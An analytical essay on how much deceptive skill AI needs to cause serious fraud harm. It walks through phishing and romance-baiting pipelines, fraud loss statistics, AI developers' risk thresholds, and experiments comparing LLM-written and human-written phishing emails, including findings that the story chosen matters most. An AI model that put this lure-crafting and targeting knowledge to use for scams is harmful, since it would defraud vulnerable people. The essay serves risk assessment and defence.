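# How Much Deceptive Skill an AI Needs to Cause Serious Harm

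## How a deception turns into a loss, and the question this raises

Much online fraud begins with a false message. In phishing, a fraudster sends a message that looks legitimate to get someone to click, log in, pay or install something. In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In business email compromise, someone posing as a colleague or supplier gets a firm to send money. All three depend heavily on written language. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write messages and hold conversations, now produce it very cheaply.

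How good at deception does an AI system have to be before people can use it to do serious harm? One answer is that it needn't be good at all. If an LLM lets a criminal approach millions of people for little money, some will fall for even clumsy attempts, so serious harm becomes possible well before any AI can match a skilled con artist. This argument is about people using AI as a tool. Whether an AI system might deceive its own developers is a separate problem.

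Discussions of "more dangerous scams" tend to conflate deceptive skill, volume and targeting, but the argument here depends on distinguishing them. Deceptive skill is how much the quality of a deception raises its chance of success when audience, volume and targeting are held fixed. Volume is the number of people approached, or of approaches made, in a given time. Targeting means choosing whom to approach and fitting the approach to that person.

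### One phishing email, step by step

In the first half of 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-2657 targeted the salaries of staff at American universities. Microsoft described how the theft worked.

The group first needed email addresses, and universities publish a lot of them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, collected staff addresses at a German university for a phishing simulation, a harmless test in which testers send people fake phishing emails and count their clicks. For 4,010 of the 7,741 employees, they found public information linked to the address. An attacker needs such information for spear phishing, in which each email is written for one recipient using facts about that person. Generic phishing sends every recipient the same message. Storm-2657's emails often fell between the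 two, because the group fitted them to the recipient's university but not to the individual.

The message then has to reach its target. Storm-2657 sent its phishing emails from real university accounts that it had already broken into. Microsoft counted 11 such accounts at three universities, which the group used to email nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Ordinary senders get fewer of their messages delivered. Even when the German university set its spam filter to let simulated phishing emails through, only 89.5% arrived.

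The recipient's first step is to follow the link. The click rate, the share of recipients who do so, measures only this step. Storm-2657's links led to pages that collected logins and, if the account had a second check, the one-time code. Many people who reach such a page don't enter their details. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) looked at 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google's form tool, and found that 13.7% of visits ended with someone submitting details. The rate for individual pages ranged from 3% to 45%.

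A phishing email of this kind involves almost no conversation. Once the criminals have a password, they work on the account instead of the person. Bursztein and colleagues, most of them at Google, planted 200 decoy logins in phishing pages and saw criminals try a fifth of them within half an hour. In real break-ins, the intruder spent about three minutes judging what the account was worth, for instance by searching old mail for bank details, and then either exploited it or gave up. During those minutes the intruder was looking for a viable target, meaning a person from whom the attacker would gain by carrying the attack through. An account that the intruder inspects and abandons is a false positive for the attacker, who has put in effort and gained nothing.

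Anyone whose pay Storm-2657 could redirect was a viable target. The group opened the employee's payroll record, replaced the bank account with one of its own, and deleted the automatic warnings that the change triggered. On the next payday, the university itself would send the money to that account. The remaining step was cash-out, which means turning stolen access or a victim's payment into money the criminal can keep. The group also used the employee's mailbox to send more phishing emails. Bursztein and colleagues found that the contacts of hijacked users later lost their own accounts 36 times as often as a random sample of users did.

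*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a visit to a phishing page was followed by fraud. Many phishing pages load images from the company they imitate, which leaves traces in that company's logs. Working with one large financial services company over a year, the researchers used these traces to match visitors to customer accounts. Of the visitors they could identify, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit. They treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't detect fraud against the many other visitors they couldn't trace to an account. However, some of the identified customers might have suffered fraud anyway, so the visits may not have caused all of it. Even with these uncertainties, most of the people who reached the page had no recorded loss at that company.

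### One romance-baiting scam, step by step

Romance-baiting follows the same steps but concentrates effort at a different point. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of whom had been trafficked into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. *Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) traces the scam's life cycle from the victims' side through 26 interviews.

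The scam starts with mass contact, through texts that appear to have been sent to a wrong number or approaches from dating and social media profiles. Most people ignore them. Those who answer get friendly questions about work, family, hobbies and investing experience, and a team uses their replies to decide whether to continue. The team looks for people who have money and seem lonely, responsive and not too sceptical, and it drops those who have little money, rarely answer or keep voicing doubts. Targeting in the first sense, choosing whom to pursue, therefore happens after contact and relies on what the targets themselves have said.

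The conversation then moves to a private messaging app and runs for weeks or months. The fraudster writes every day, remembers details, plays a consistent, wealthy character, and gradually reveals a talent for investing. Once the victim trusts the character, a senior member of the operation takes over and introduces an investment platform that the criminals control. Early deposits show a profit, and the victim can often withdraw some of it. The criminals then pressure the victim into making larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform shows fees, freezes or errors, which the criminals use as pretexts to demand more payments. Meanwhile, the operation launders the deposits through long chains of transactions. Gressel and colleagues report that individual losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

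Most of the labour goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, while the other 13% did everything else, including extracting the money, laundering it and running the technology. A false positive here therefore wastes far more time than the three minutes an account hijacker spends. A person who chats happily for six weeks and never invests has used up six weeks of somebody's working time, which is why these operations screen so hard at the start.

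### The loss as a product of five factors

Both crimes fit one piece of bookkeeping:

**Expected loss = people approached × share reached × share who respond × share who go on to pay × average loss**

This equation is true by definition as long as each share has the right denominator. The share who respond is a share of the people reached, and the share who pay is a share of those who responded. In the German simulation, 3,310 people were meant to get an LLM-written spear phishing email, 3,177 emails arrived and 330 recipients clicked. The share who responded is therefore 330 out of 3,177, or 10.4%. Dividing by the 3,310 people approached would give 10.0%. Nobody loses money in a simulation, so the last two factors stay unknown.

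"Pay" must cover an employee whose salary is diverted as well as an investor who sends a deposit. The average loss excludes money that banks stop or recover. A refund from the bank's own funds doesn't reduce the loss, because the bank then bears it.

In an invented campaign, a criminal messages 100,000 people and 80% of the messages arrive, so 80,000 people see one. Then 5% of them, or 4,000, respond, and 1% of those, or 40, pay. The 40 victims lose $2,000 each, or $80,000 in total.

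Suppose a cheaper and much cruder method lets the criminal approach a hundred times as many people, but the share who respond falls to a hundredth of what it was. The two changes cancel, since 100 × 1/100 = 1, and the loss is again $80,000. They cancel only if the other three factors stay the same. Each of the last three rows of the table starts from the crude campaign and changes one more thing.

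| Invented case | Approached | Reached | Respond | Pay | Average loss | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 100,000 | 80% | 5% | 1% | $2,000 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Crude campaign, 100 times the volume | 10,000,000 | 80% | 0.05% | 1% | $2,000 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Spam filters notice the flood | 10,000,000 | 20% | 0.05% | 1% | $2,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
| The extra people have less money | 10,000,000 | 80% | 0.05% | 1% | $500 | 40 | $20,000 |
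| Only the most trusting respond | 10,000,000 | 80% | 0.05% | 4% | $2,000 | 160 | $320,000 |

The last row matters as much as the two above it. Higher volume can lower the other factors, but crudeness can also raise one of them if it puts off exactly the people who would never have paid. We can't tell from the identity which of these happens, so we need evidence about each factor and about how they change together.

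It also leaves out the criminal's costs, which limit how many people get approached. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an LLM-written personalised email at about three cents. At that price, the crude campaign would cost $300,000 to send and bring in at most $80,000. A generic message avoids most of this cost because the criminal writes it only once. Whether a message is cheap therefore depends on what an average attempt earns, and even three cents can be too much when success rates are very low.

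### What an AI could change

The cost per message is the most obvious candidate. The three cents above paid for a web search, a profile of the recipient and a finished email. This took about 45 seconds on a single rented processor, compared with seven minutes per person for a researcher working by hand. Savings like this affect the number of people approached.

The quality of a deception affects what share of targets respond and perhaps what share pay. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning, notes that AI tools correct human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. It also lists invented profile pictures, cloned voices and live fake video, which could keep a false identity believable for longer.

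Gathering personal details used to take a lot of work because someone had to look them up. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, built a tool that researched its targets automatically, and its profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. Software like this makes it easier to fit a message to its reader. Finding out who has money and would part with it is harder, and an accurate profile of someone's job and interests may not help much.

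An LLM could also extend the conversation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them mentioned using it in daily work, mostly to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies. A few operations were testing set-ups that let one worker run several chats at once. None of the insiders described an LLM running the whole trust-building stage alone. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

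The same insiders also described working in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian with an LLM's help. A gang that once had fluent writers in only one or two languages can therefore usefully approach more people, who no longer see the awkward phrasing that used to warn them.

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. The higher profit could come from lower costs, more victims or larger losses per victim. Only the last two directly add to the harm, so the figure doesn't show how much more harm people suffer.

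### The argument under test

Set out plainly, the case for worrying about poor deception at scale has six premises:

1. Many small losses can add up to serious harm.
2. Poor deception still fools some people.
3. AI makes attempts very cheap.
4. More attempts bring more victims.
5. Criminals can take the victims' money.
6. All this comes before AI deceives as well as experts do.

The conclusion is that AI deception becomes dangerous before it becomes highly skilled. "Poor" here means much less successful than a skilled human fraudster would be with the same people.

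The second through fifth premises could all be true and the harm could still be small, because each involves a quantity that might be too low. "Some people," for example, could mean one in a hundred or one in ten million, and multiplying a very small share by a very large number can give almost any result.

The claim about small losses concerns the total on the left of the identity, where ten thousand losses of $100 count the same as one loss of $1 million. Whether they should count the same depends partly on what harm is. The claim that poor deception fools some people concerns both the share who respond and the share who pay, and a click is evidence only that someone responded. Whether an attempt takes little money or effort depends on what counts as an attempt. In phishing, an attempt is one email. In romance-baiting, it is a short greeting followed, if the target responds, by two months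 of conversation.

The number of victims rises in proportion to the number of attempts only if the extra attempts reach viable targets whom earlier ones missed. A tenth message to the same inbox, or a message that a filter deletes, adds to the volume but perhaps not to the number of victims. Taking the money then depends on banks, employers and cash-out, where the quality of the writing may hardly matter.

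The premise about timing has to be checked separately for each task. An LLM could match an expert at writing one email but fall well short over weeks of conversation, or the other way round. If models had already caught up with experts at some kind of fraud by the time attempts became cheap, there would be no period in which poor deception was the main concern for that kind of fraud.

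## What counts as serious harm

The argument's first premise is that many small losses can add up to serious harm. This is true as arithmetic, but "serious harm" can mean at least three things, and what a criminal would need to do depends on which is meant.

Serious harm can be the sum of many modest losses. If a million people lose $500 each, criminals have taken $500 million, even though most of the victims will recover. No single deception has to be good, but the scam has to reach many people. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, criminals need a billion attempts to defraud a million people. At one in a hundred thousand, they need a hundred billion, or about a dozen for every person alive. So even a scam that relies on volume needs some minimum of skill.

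Serious harm can also mean ruin for one person. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and FRONTLINE, describes how Simon, a widower, lost $800,000 within months to someone posing as a woman named Emily. He was left with $185,000 in debt, plus tens of thousands of dollars in tax on the money he had withdrawn. Ruin depends on what the victim had to begin with, so losing $2,000 can ruin someone without savings. To take everything from a person like Simon, a criminal has to keep his trust through one payment after another. Skill therefore matters much more, although contacting many people still helps the criminal find him. Ruin doesn't always take months. Some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert from a bank, and the criminals persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. According to the US Federal Trade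 Commission (FTC, 2026), these victims' losses are often limited only by how much money they have.

The third possibility is a single large event, such as a breach of the computer systems that run a hospital or a power grid. The attacker may need to deceive only one person, if that person has the right access. Suppose an email has a 1% chance of fooling each of a company's 500 employees, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one employee who reports the email can warn the rest. Even so, a mediocre email sent to enough staff has a good chance of getting somebody's password. The attacker usually still has to get from that account to the systems that run the hospital or grid, which mostly takes hacking skill.

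Other intrusions need a much longer deception. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people to get hired as remote IT workers under false pretences, and the FBI has seen some of them use their access to steal sensitive company data. These workers have to keep up the deception through a job application and then daily contact with colleagues.

### What Americans report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for the year, 26% more money than in 2024. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI. Dividing the losses for each type of crime by the number of complaints gives very different averages:

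| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
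| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,370 |
| All crime types, including those not shown | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of the complaints but 1% of the losses, while investment fraud accounts for 7% of the complaints and 41% of the losses. The average loss per complaint is therefore about a hundred times as large for investment fraud as for phishing. It is higher still for business email compromise, probably because the victim is often a firm that routinely sends large payments.

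Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency schemes that work much like romance-baiting. The costliest fraud in the FBI's records therefore requires both contacting many people and persuading them over a long period. A poor deceiver that can send many messages could make the contacts but might well fail at the persuasion.

However, the averages don't measure how much damage phishing does. Phishing could be the first step in many expensive crimes and still have a low average loss in this table, because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal phishes a password and uses it to redirect a company's payment, the whole loss may appear under business email compromise. People who report a phishing email without having lost anything can also add to the count and lower the average.

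Complaints of investment fraud rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984, while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Total losses rose because more people complained. We'd expect this pattern if criminals were reaching more people without getting better at extracting money from them, or if victims had become more willing to complain.

In September 2026, AP reported from FTC data that Americans had lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in the previous year. The FTC's statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), bases this total on 3 million fraud reports and attributes about half of the money, $7.9 billion, to investment scams. The FBI passes some of its complaints on to the FTC's database, so the $15.9 billion overlaps with the FBI's $20.9 billion and the two can't be added together.

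### How much goes unreported

Both totals include only what people chose to report. Many victims don't report their losses because they are ashamed or expect the police to do nothing, and some don't yet know they are victims. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know it was a scam.

To estimate the true losses for 2024, the FTC (2025) divided reported losses by its estimates of the share that people report. It took these estimates from a study that compared customer records from nine of the FTC's own fraud cases with the complaints the agency had received about the same companies. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, and in cases with a higher average loss, 6.7% had. Applying these rates to all reported losses gives a total of $195.9 billion. The FTC also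 made a very conservative estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The bracket figures below are calculated from the FTC's reported losses and rates, so they add up to its totals only approximately.

| Size of individual loss | Reported for 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
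| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | about $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two estimates differ only in what they assume about the largest losses. Of the people who reported losing money, 13% lost $10,000 or more, but their losses made up 93% of the total. None of the nine cases in the study had an average loss that high, so applying the 6.7% rate to these losses is a guess. Somebody who has lost their retirement savings may be much more likely to complain than somebody who has lost $1,500. AP's figure of "close to $200 billion" in real losses is the top of this range.

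Small losses can add up to serious harm. In the table, losses under $1,000 come to $7.7 billion once the FTC multiplies them by 50 to allow for a 2.0% reporting rate. But they make up only about 25% of the low estimate and 4% of the high one. Most of the money comes from people who each lost a great deal, and among older adults this group has grown fastest. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%, while the number who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39%. A crude scam that never takes more than a few hundred dollars from anyone would add to the smaller part of the total losses.

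Surveys can avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people what they have lost, but a few answers can determine the result. In a survey of 2,000 people in a country with 260 million adults, each respondent stands for 130,000 people. A single respondent who reports losing $50,000 adds $6.5 billion to the national estimate. If that person lost $500 and typed two extra zeros, nearly all of the $6.5 billion is a mistake. Another sample of the same size might include three people with losses that large, or none.

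These errors don't cancel out, either. People who lost nothing can misremember or invent a loss, but they can't report a negative one, so false answers from this large group can only raise the total. Asking whether people have lost anything at all gives a more reliable result, because each respondent can count as at most one victim. In a poll by AP and the research centre NORC, three in ten Americans said they had personally lost money or information to scams.

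Consumer advocates have published estimates between the FTC's two figures. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion or more for 2024. The group's figure for 2025 is $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group builds on the FBI's data, and each estimate is about seven times the FBI's total for the same year. The 26% increase between them therefore seems to repeat the increase in reported losses rather than provide separate evidence that fraud has grown.

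### Harm that a dollar total misses

Money is a particularly bad measure of the harm from sextortion, in which a criminal obtains sexual images of someone and threatens to publish them. It often begins with a simple deception, in which the criminal pretends to be someone the victim's age who wants a relationship. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of the complaints and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 each. Hardly anyone would consider this one of the least serious crimes in the FBI's records, but it would rank as one by dollars lost.

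Fraud that takes a lot of money also causes other kinds of harm. The FBI referred 38 of the 3,780 investment fraud victims it contacted to a specialist for suicide intervention. AP and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims of online scams. Several had contemplated suicide, and two had attempted it. People who agree to talk to journalists aren't a representative sample, so the interviews can't give us a rate. They do suggest that financial losses alone understate the harm to people who lose everything. Many of the victims also described ridicule from friends and family, and Simon is too ashamed to tell most of his family about the crime.

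Some of the harm falls on the people who send the messages, such as the trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. If LLMs became cheaper than forced labour, this harm could shrink while fraud victims lost more, and a count of fraud losses would leave out the reduced harm to workers.

The FBI's records also capture little of the cost of a single large event, such as a ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks an organisation's computers until it pays. In 2025, IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints, more than 2,000 of them from critical sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing, with total losses of just $32 million. That sum usually leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of outside help with recovery. Some organisations report no loss at all. A hospital that had to turn patients away for a week could add almost nothing to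 the total. Attackers can also get in through software flaws, so deception causes only part of this harm.

### Where developers and regulators draw the line

Several AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Such a rule can be based on how well the model deceives or on how much damage people could do with it. A rule based only on deceptive skill would miss the danger described in the argument about poor deception at scale.

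The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based its persuasion risk levels on skill. Persuasion was one of four risks it tracked, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the "Critical" level if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. A chatbot that fooled one person in ten thousand would be far below this level, no matter how many people it talked to.

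In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also meet four other conditions before OpenAI tracks it closely:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
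- Tests can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm is "net new", which means that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without advanced AI.
- The damage is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. Its explanation mostly concerns political manipulation and doesn't mention fraud. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

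The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning for the change unconvincing. He also reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as one of the "research categories" that the company studies but does not fully track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

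Fraud would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. All the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 come to about a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean. Even the FTC's high estimate for 2024 falls slightly short of that, and it covers every kind of consumer fraud in the United States, with or without AI. To cause severe harm there through fraud alone, an AI system would have to roughly double that estimate. Deception that leads to a single large event is more likely to qualify. One of OpenAI's research categories is the ability to carry out a long cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed," which trick people into giving access. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it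 couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model.

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains how Meta updated its rules in April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, one of which is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" through scaled-up, long-form fraud, extortion and scams. AI could cause this by automating tasks such as choosing victims, writing messages, building trust and moving money, at a significantly lower cost or in less time than would otherwise be possible. Meta's examples of the abilities required are running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money through long chains of transfers, neither of which is about being unusually persuasive. Meta does mention skill under a different outcome, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or major financial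 losses, where one relevant ability is writing personalised phishing messages at massive scale "with a high success rate."

A model that deceived people unskillfully but at very low cost could therefore cross Meta's line, at least on paper. But Meta gives no figure for "significant financial loss," so outsiders can't tell whether $1 billion would be enough or it would take $100 billion. Meta's general criteria, which resemble those OpenAI developed by drawing on an earlier version of Meta's framework, also fit fraud rather awkwardly. Criminals already run scams on a huge scale, so additional scams are "net new" only if AI greatly changes their scale or cost. Losses from fraud also build up gradually, and Meta leaves some gradual harms to its other safety processes.

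Google DeepMind and the European Union both use the term "harmful manipulation." In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for it to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Because both conditions are required, a weak manipulator with enormous reach might not qualify even if it met the harm condition.

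The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, came out in July 2025. Providers of the most advanced models who sign it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies set their own measurable risk levels, so the code doesn't fix how skilled a model must be or how much damage it must do. The definition could cover mass fraud or an attack on the head of a power company, but it doesn't cover a retiree who loses everything to a single scammer.

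## Deceptive skill and how much it raises success

A rule based on how well a model deceives needs some way to measure deceptive skill, and so does the premise that poor deception still fools some people. In a written scam, this skill has at least four parts:

- Fluency means that the text reads as though a competent speaker of the language wrote it.
- Plausibility means that the story hangs together and the supposed sender might really make this request.
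- Fit with the reader's situation means that the reader has some reason to expect the message, like a notice about health insurance in the month when staff renew it.
- Adjustment to replies means changing course when the reader asks a question or hesitates.

Fit overlaps with targeting because both depend on knowing something about the reader, but we can separate them by holding that knowledge fixed. If two writers know the same facts about the same person and one gets more clicks, the difference is skill. Finding out more facts or choosing someone else is targeting. More facts don't guarantee a better message, because a wrong or unusual workplace detail can give the scam away, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026).

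Skill at deception is different from skill at open argument. Somebody who argues openly for a policy gives reasons the reader can check and reject, whereas a phishing email about a payroll problem relies on the reader's false belief about who sent it. A model could therefore be excellent at debate and mediocre at phishing, or the other way round.

Deceptive skill is also different from an AI system's own tendency to deceive. A model that never misleads its user can still write an email that the user sends to mislead someone else.

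### AI against human writers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, tested 112 volunteers from universities in 2023. Each volunteer got one of four versions, assigned at random, of a fake offer for a coffee-shop gift card. The first, the control, was an ordinary scam email from an online database. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote the second by itself. The researchers wrote the third themselves using the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing phishing that one of them, Arun Vishwanath, had developed from real scams. Under these rules, a good email looks legitimate, makes sense for its particular reader and behaves as the reader expects. The fourth version combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad.

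In 2024, Heiding and colleagues ran a second test, with 101 people and the automated research tool described earlier. For one group, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the tool's profile of each person to write a separate email. For a second group, the researchers could correct the AI's work before the email went out. The "human experts" were the researchers themselves, who wrote one email about joining a research project and sent it to everyone in their group. The control group got an adapted spam email about a research workshop.

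| Who wrote the email | Clicked, 2023 test | Clicked, 2024 test | 95% interval, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scammers (control) | 19–28% | 12% (3 of 26) | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% (13 of 24) | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% (14 of 26) | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% (14 of 25) | 37–73% |

The 2023 results are ranges because 35 people never answered the follow-up email. The lower figure counts everyone, while the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered, since they may never have read the message. On either count, GPT-4 alone did about 1.6 times as well as the control and much worse than the human version. The human version named the reader's university and GPT-4's email did not, which may explain some of the gap.

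In 2024 the AI and the experts tied, but groups of about 25 people are too small to establish much. The last column gives the range of true click rates that would fit each result reasonably well, which is nearly 40 points wide for both the AI and the experts. The AI's true click rate could be more than 25 points above or below the experts'. Its lead over the control group is much harder to explain as luck, although the size of that lead is also uncertain. In an early version of the same study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) called the AI emails "350% better than the control group." Based on the exact counts, the AI emails' click rate was 4.7 times the control group's, and the true ratio could be anything from about 1.5 to 14.

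In 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link covered a large block of text by mistake. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance, but without the mistake the experts' click rate might have been closer to 38% than to the actual 54%.

Human help barely raised the click rate, from 14 of 26 people to 14 of 25. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, usually by only a word or two. They also judged that 71% of the AI's unassisted emails needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. Every 2023 figure in that comparison is a multiple of 25%, so those figures may be based on as few as four emails.

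The early version of the study presents the tie as a significant improvement on the year before. AI did catch up with the experts, but better models may not be the only reason. In 2023, GPT-4 worked from a brief request. The 2024 tool had a profile of each reader and a long set of instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing, so the instructions supplied some human skill. The tool also had far more information about each reader than the experts used in their single email, so the tie reflects targeting as well as skill.

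A stricter test of skill would give both writers the same information. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) came close to this in a test on 9,129 employees of a large public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from identical briefs, and the researchers lightly edited the professional's so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the professional's from 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was clearly ahead on only one of the three subjects, an upcoming solar eclipse, where its email got clicks from 10.3% of recipients and the professional's from 6.7%.

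Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) covers a longer period. Hoxhunt sells phishing training that can include the AI agent in its tests, so it benefits if customers believe AI phishing is improving. In 2023, 2.9% of recipients clicked on the AI's emails and 4.2% on those of the company's human testers. By November 2024 the rates were 2.1% for the AI and 2.3% for the humans, and in March 2025 the AI's rate was higher, at 2.78% compared with 2.25%.

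Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement relative to humans. But the AI's click rate was slightly lower in March 2025 than in 2023, while the humans' rate fell by almost half. The method also changed. In 2023, humans and ChatGPT worked from a single prompt. The later rounds used an agent that knew each reader's role and country and sometimes improved an email a human had written.

The last two rounds are easier to compare because they used broadly the same method. In the few months between them, the click rate for the AI's emails rose by about a third, while the rate for human-written emails barely changed. The AI sent 70,000 emails in each round, so chance differences in who received them probably don't explain the rise. However, Hoxhunt doesn't say how many human-written emails it used for comparison, or whether it chose at random who received which kind.

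### The story matters more than the wording

In Bethany and colleagues' test, switching between GPT-4 and the professional changed the overall click rate by about one percentage point, while changing the story had a much larger effect. Emails that seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor had a 21.5% click rate, compared with 8.4% for emails about the eclipse and 4.7% for a job offer. The supervisor story depends on more than skill, because a real criminal would need access to the supervisor's account and would have to know who reports to whom.

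Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found an even wider range without any such access. Over eight months, they sent ten phishing emails in randomly assigned orders to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each email had the same text for every recipient. One about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%, about 17 times as many. An email about enrolling in staff benefits, a theme similar to vacation policy, fooled only 7.6%. By comparison, training the staff lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

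Dameff (2025), one of the hospital researchers, concluded in the conference talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

This makes it risky to compare one AI email with one human email. The intervals in the table account for luck in who received each email but not in which story the writer chose. The experts in the 2024 test chose only one story, and a slightly better or worse one might have made the AI clearly lose or clearly win.

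It also suggests that fluency is the least important part of deceptive skill once a message is reasonably well written. An LLM that comes up with a story the reader was half expecting could help a scammer much more than one that only fixes grammar.

### Why one test finds 54% and another under 3%

The people in these tests were in very different situations. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up through university groups and flyers, told the researchers what they worked on and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails," but the researchers didn't mention phishing. An email about the volunteers' own research was close to what they had been told to expect. Hoxhunt's recipients worked for companies that use its training platform, so they had reason to suspect that an odd email was a test. Hoxhunt also credits its training with protecting people, although the small effect of training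 at the hospital suggests that other differences, such as the choice of story, may matter more.

Email filters also affect the results. The hospital and the university in Bethany and colleagues' study both let simulated phishing emails bypass their filters. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 test, the emails had to pass ordinary filters, which blocked several crude emails during trial runs but none of the AI's. The researchers reworded or dropped the blocked emails, so the control group's 12% applies only to crude emails that could get through. A real crude campaign would lose some of its messages before anyone could click.

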